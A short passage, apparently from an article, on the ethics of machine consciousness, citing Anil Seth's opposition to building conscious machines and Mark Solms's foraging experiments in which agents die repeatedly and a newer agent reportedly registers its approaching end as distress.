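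Seth also thinks nobody should try to create a conscious machine for its own sake, because it might suffer in ways people fail to recognise. He again calls the attempt a bad idea in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026). According to Conscium, Solms takes the moral questions very seriously. Those questions would quickly become pressing if he succeeded, because these experiments work by letting agents die. In the main foraging experiment, a single algorithm could go through 240,000 trials. Solms and colleagues say their newer agent registers its approaching end as distress.
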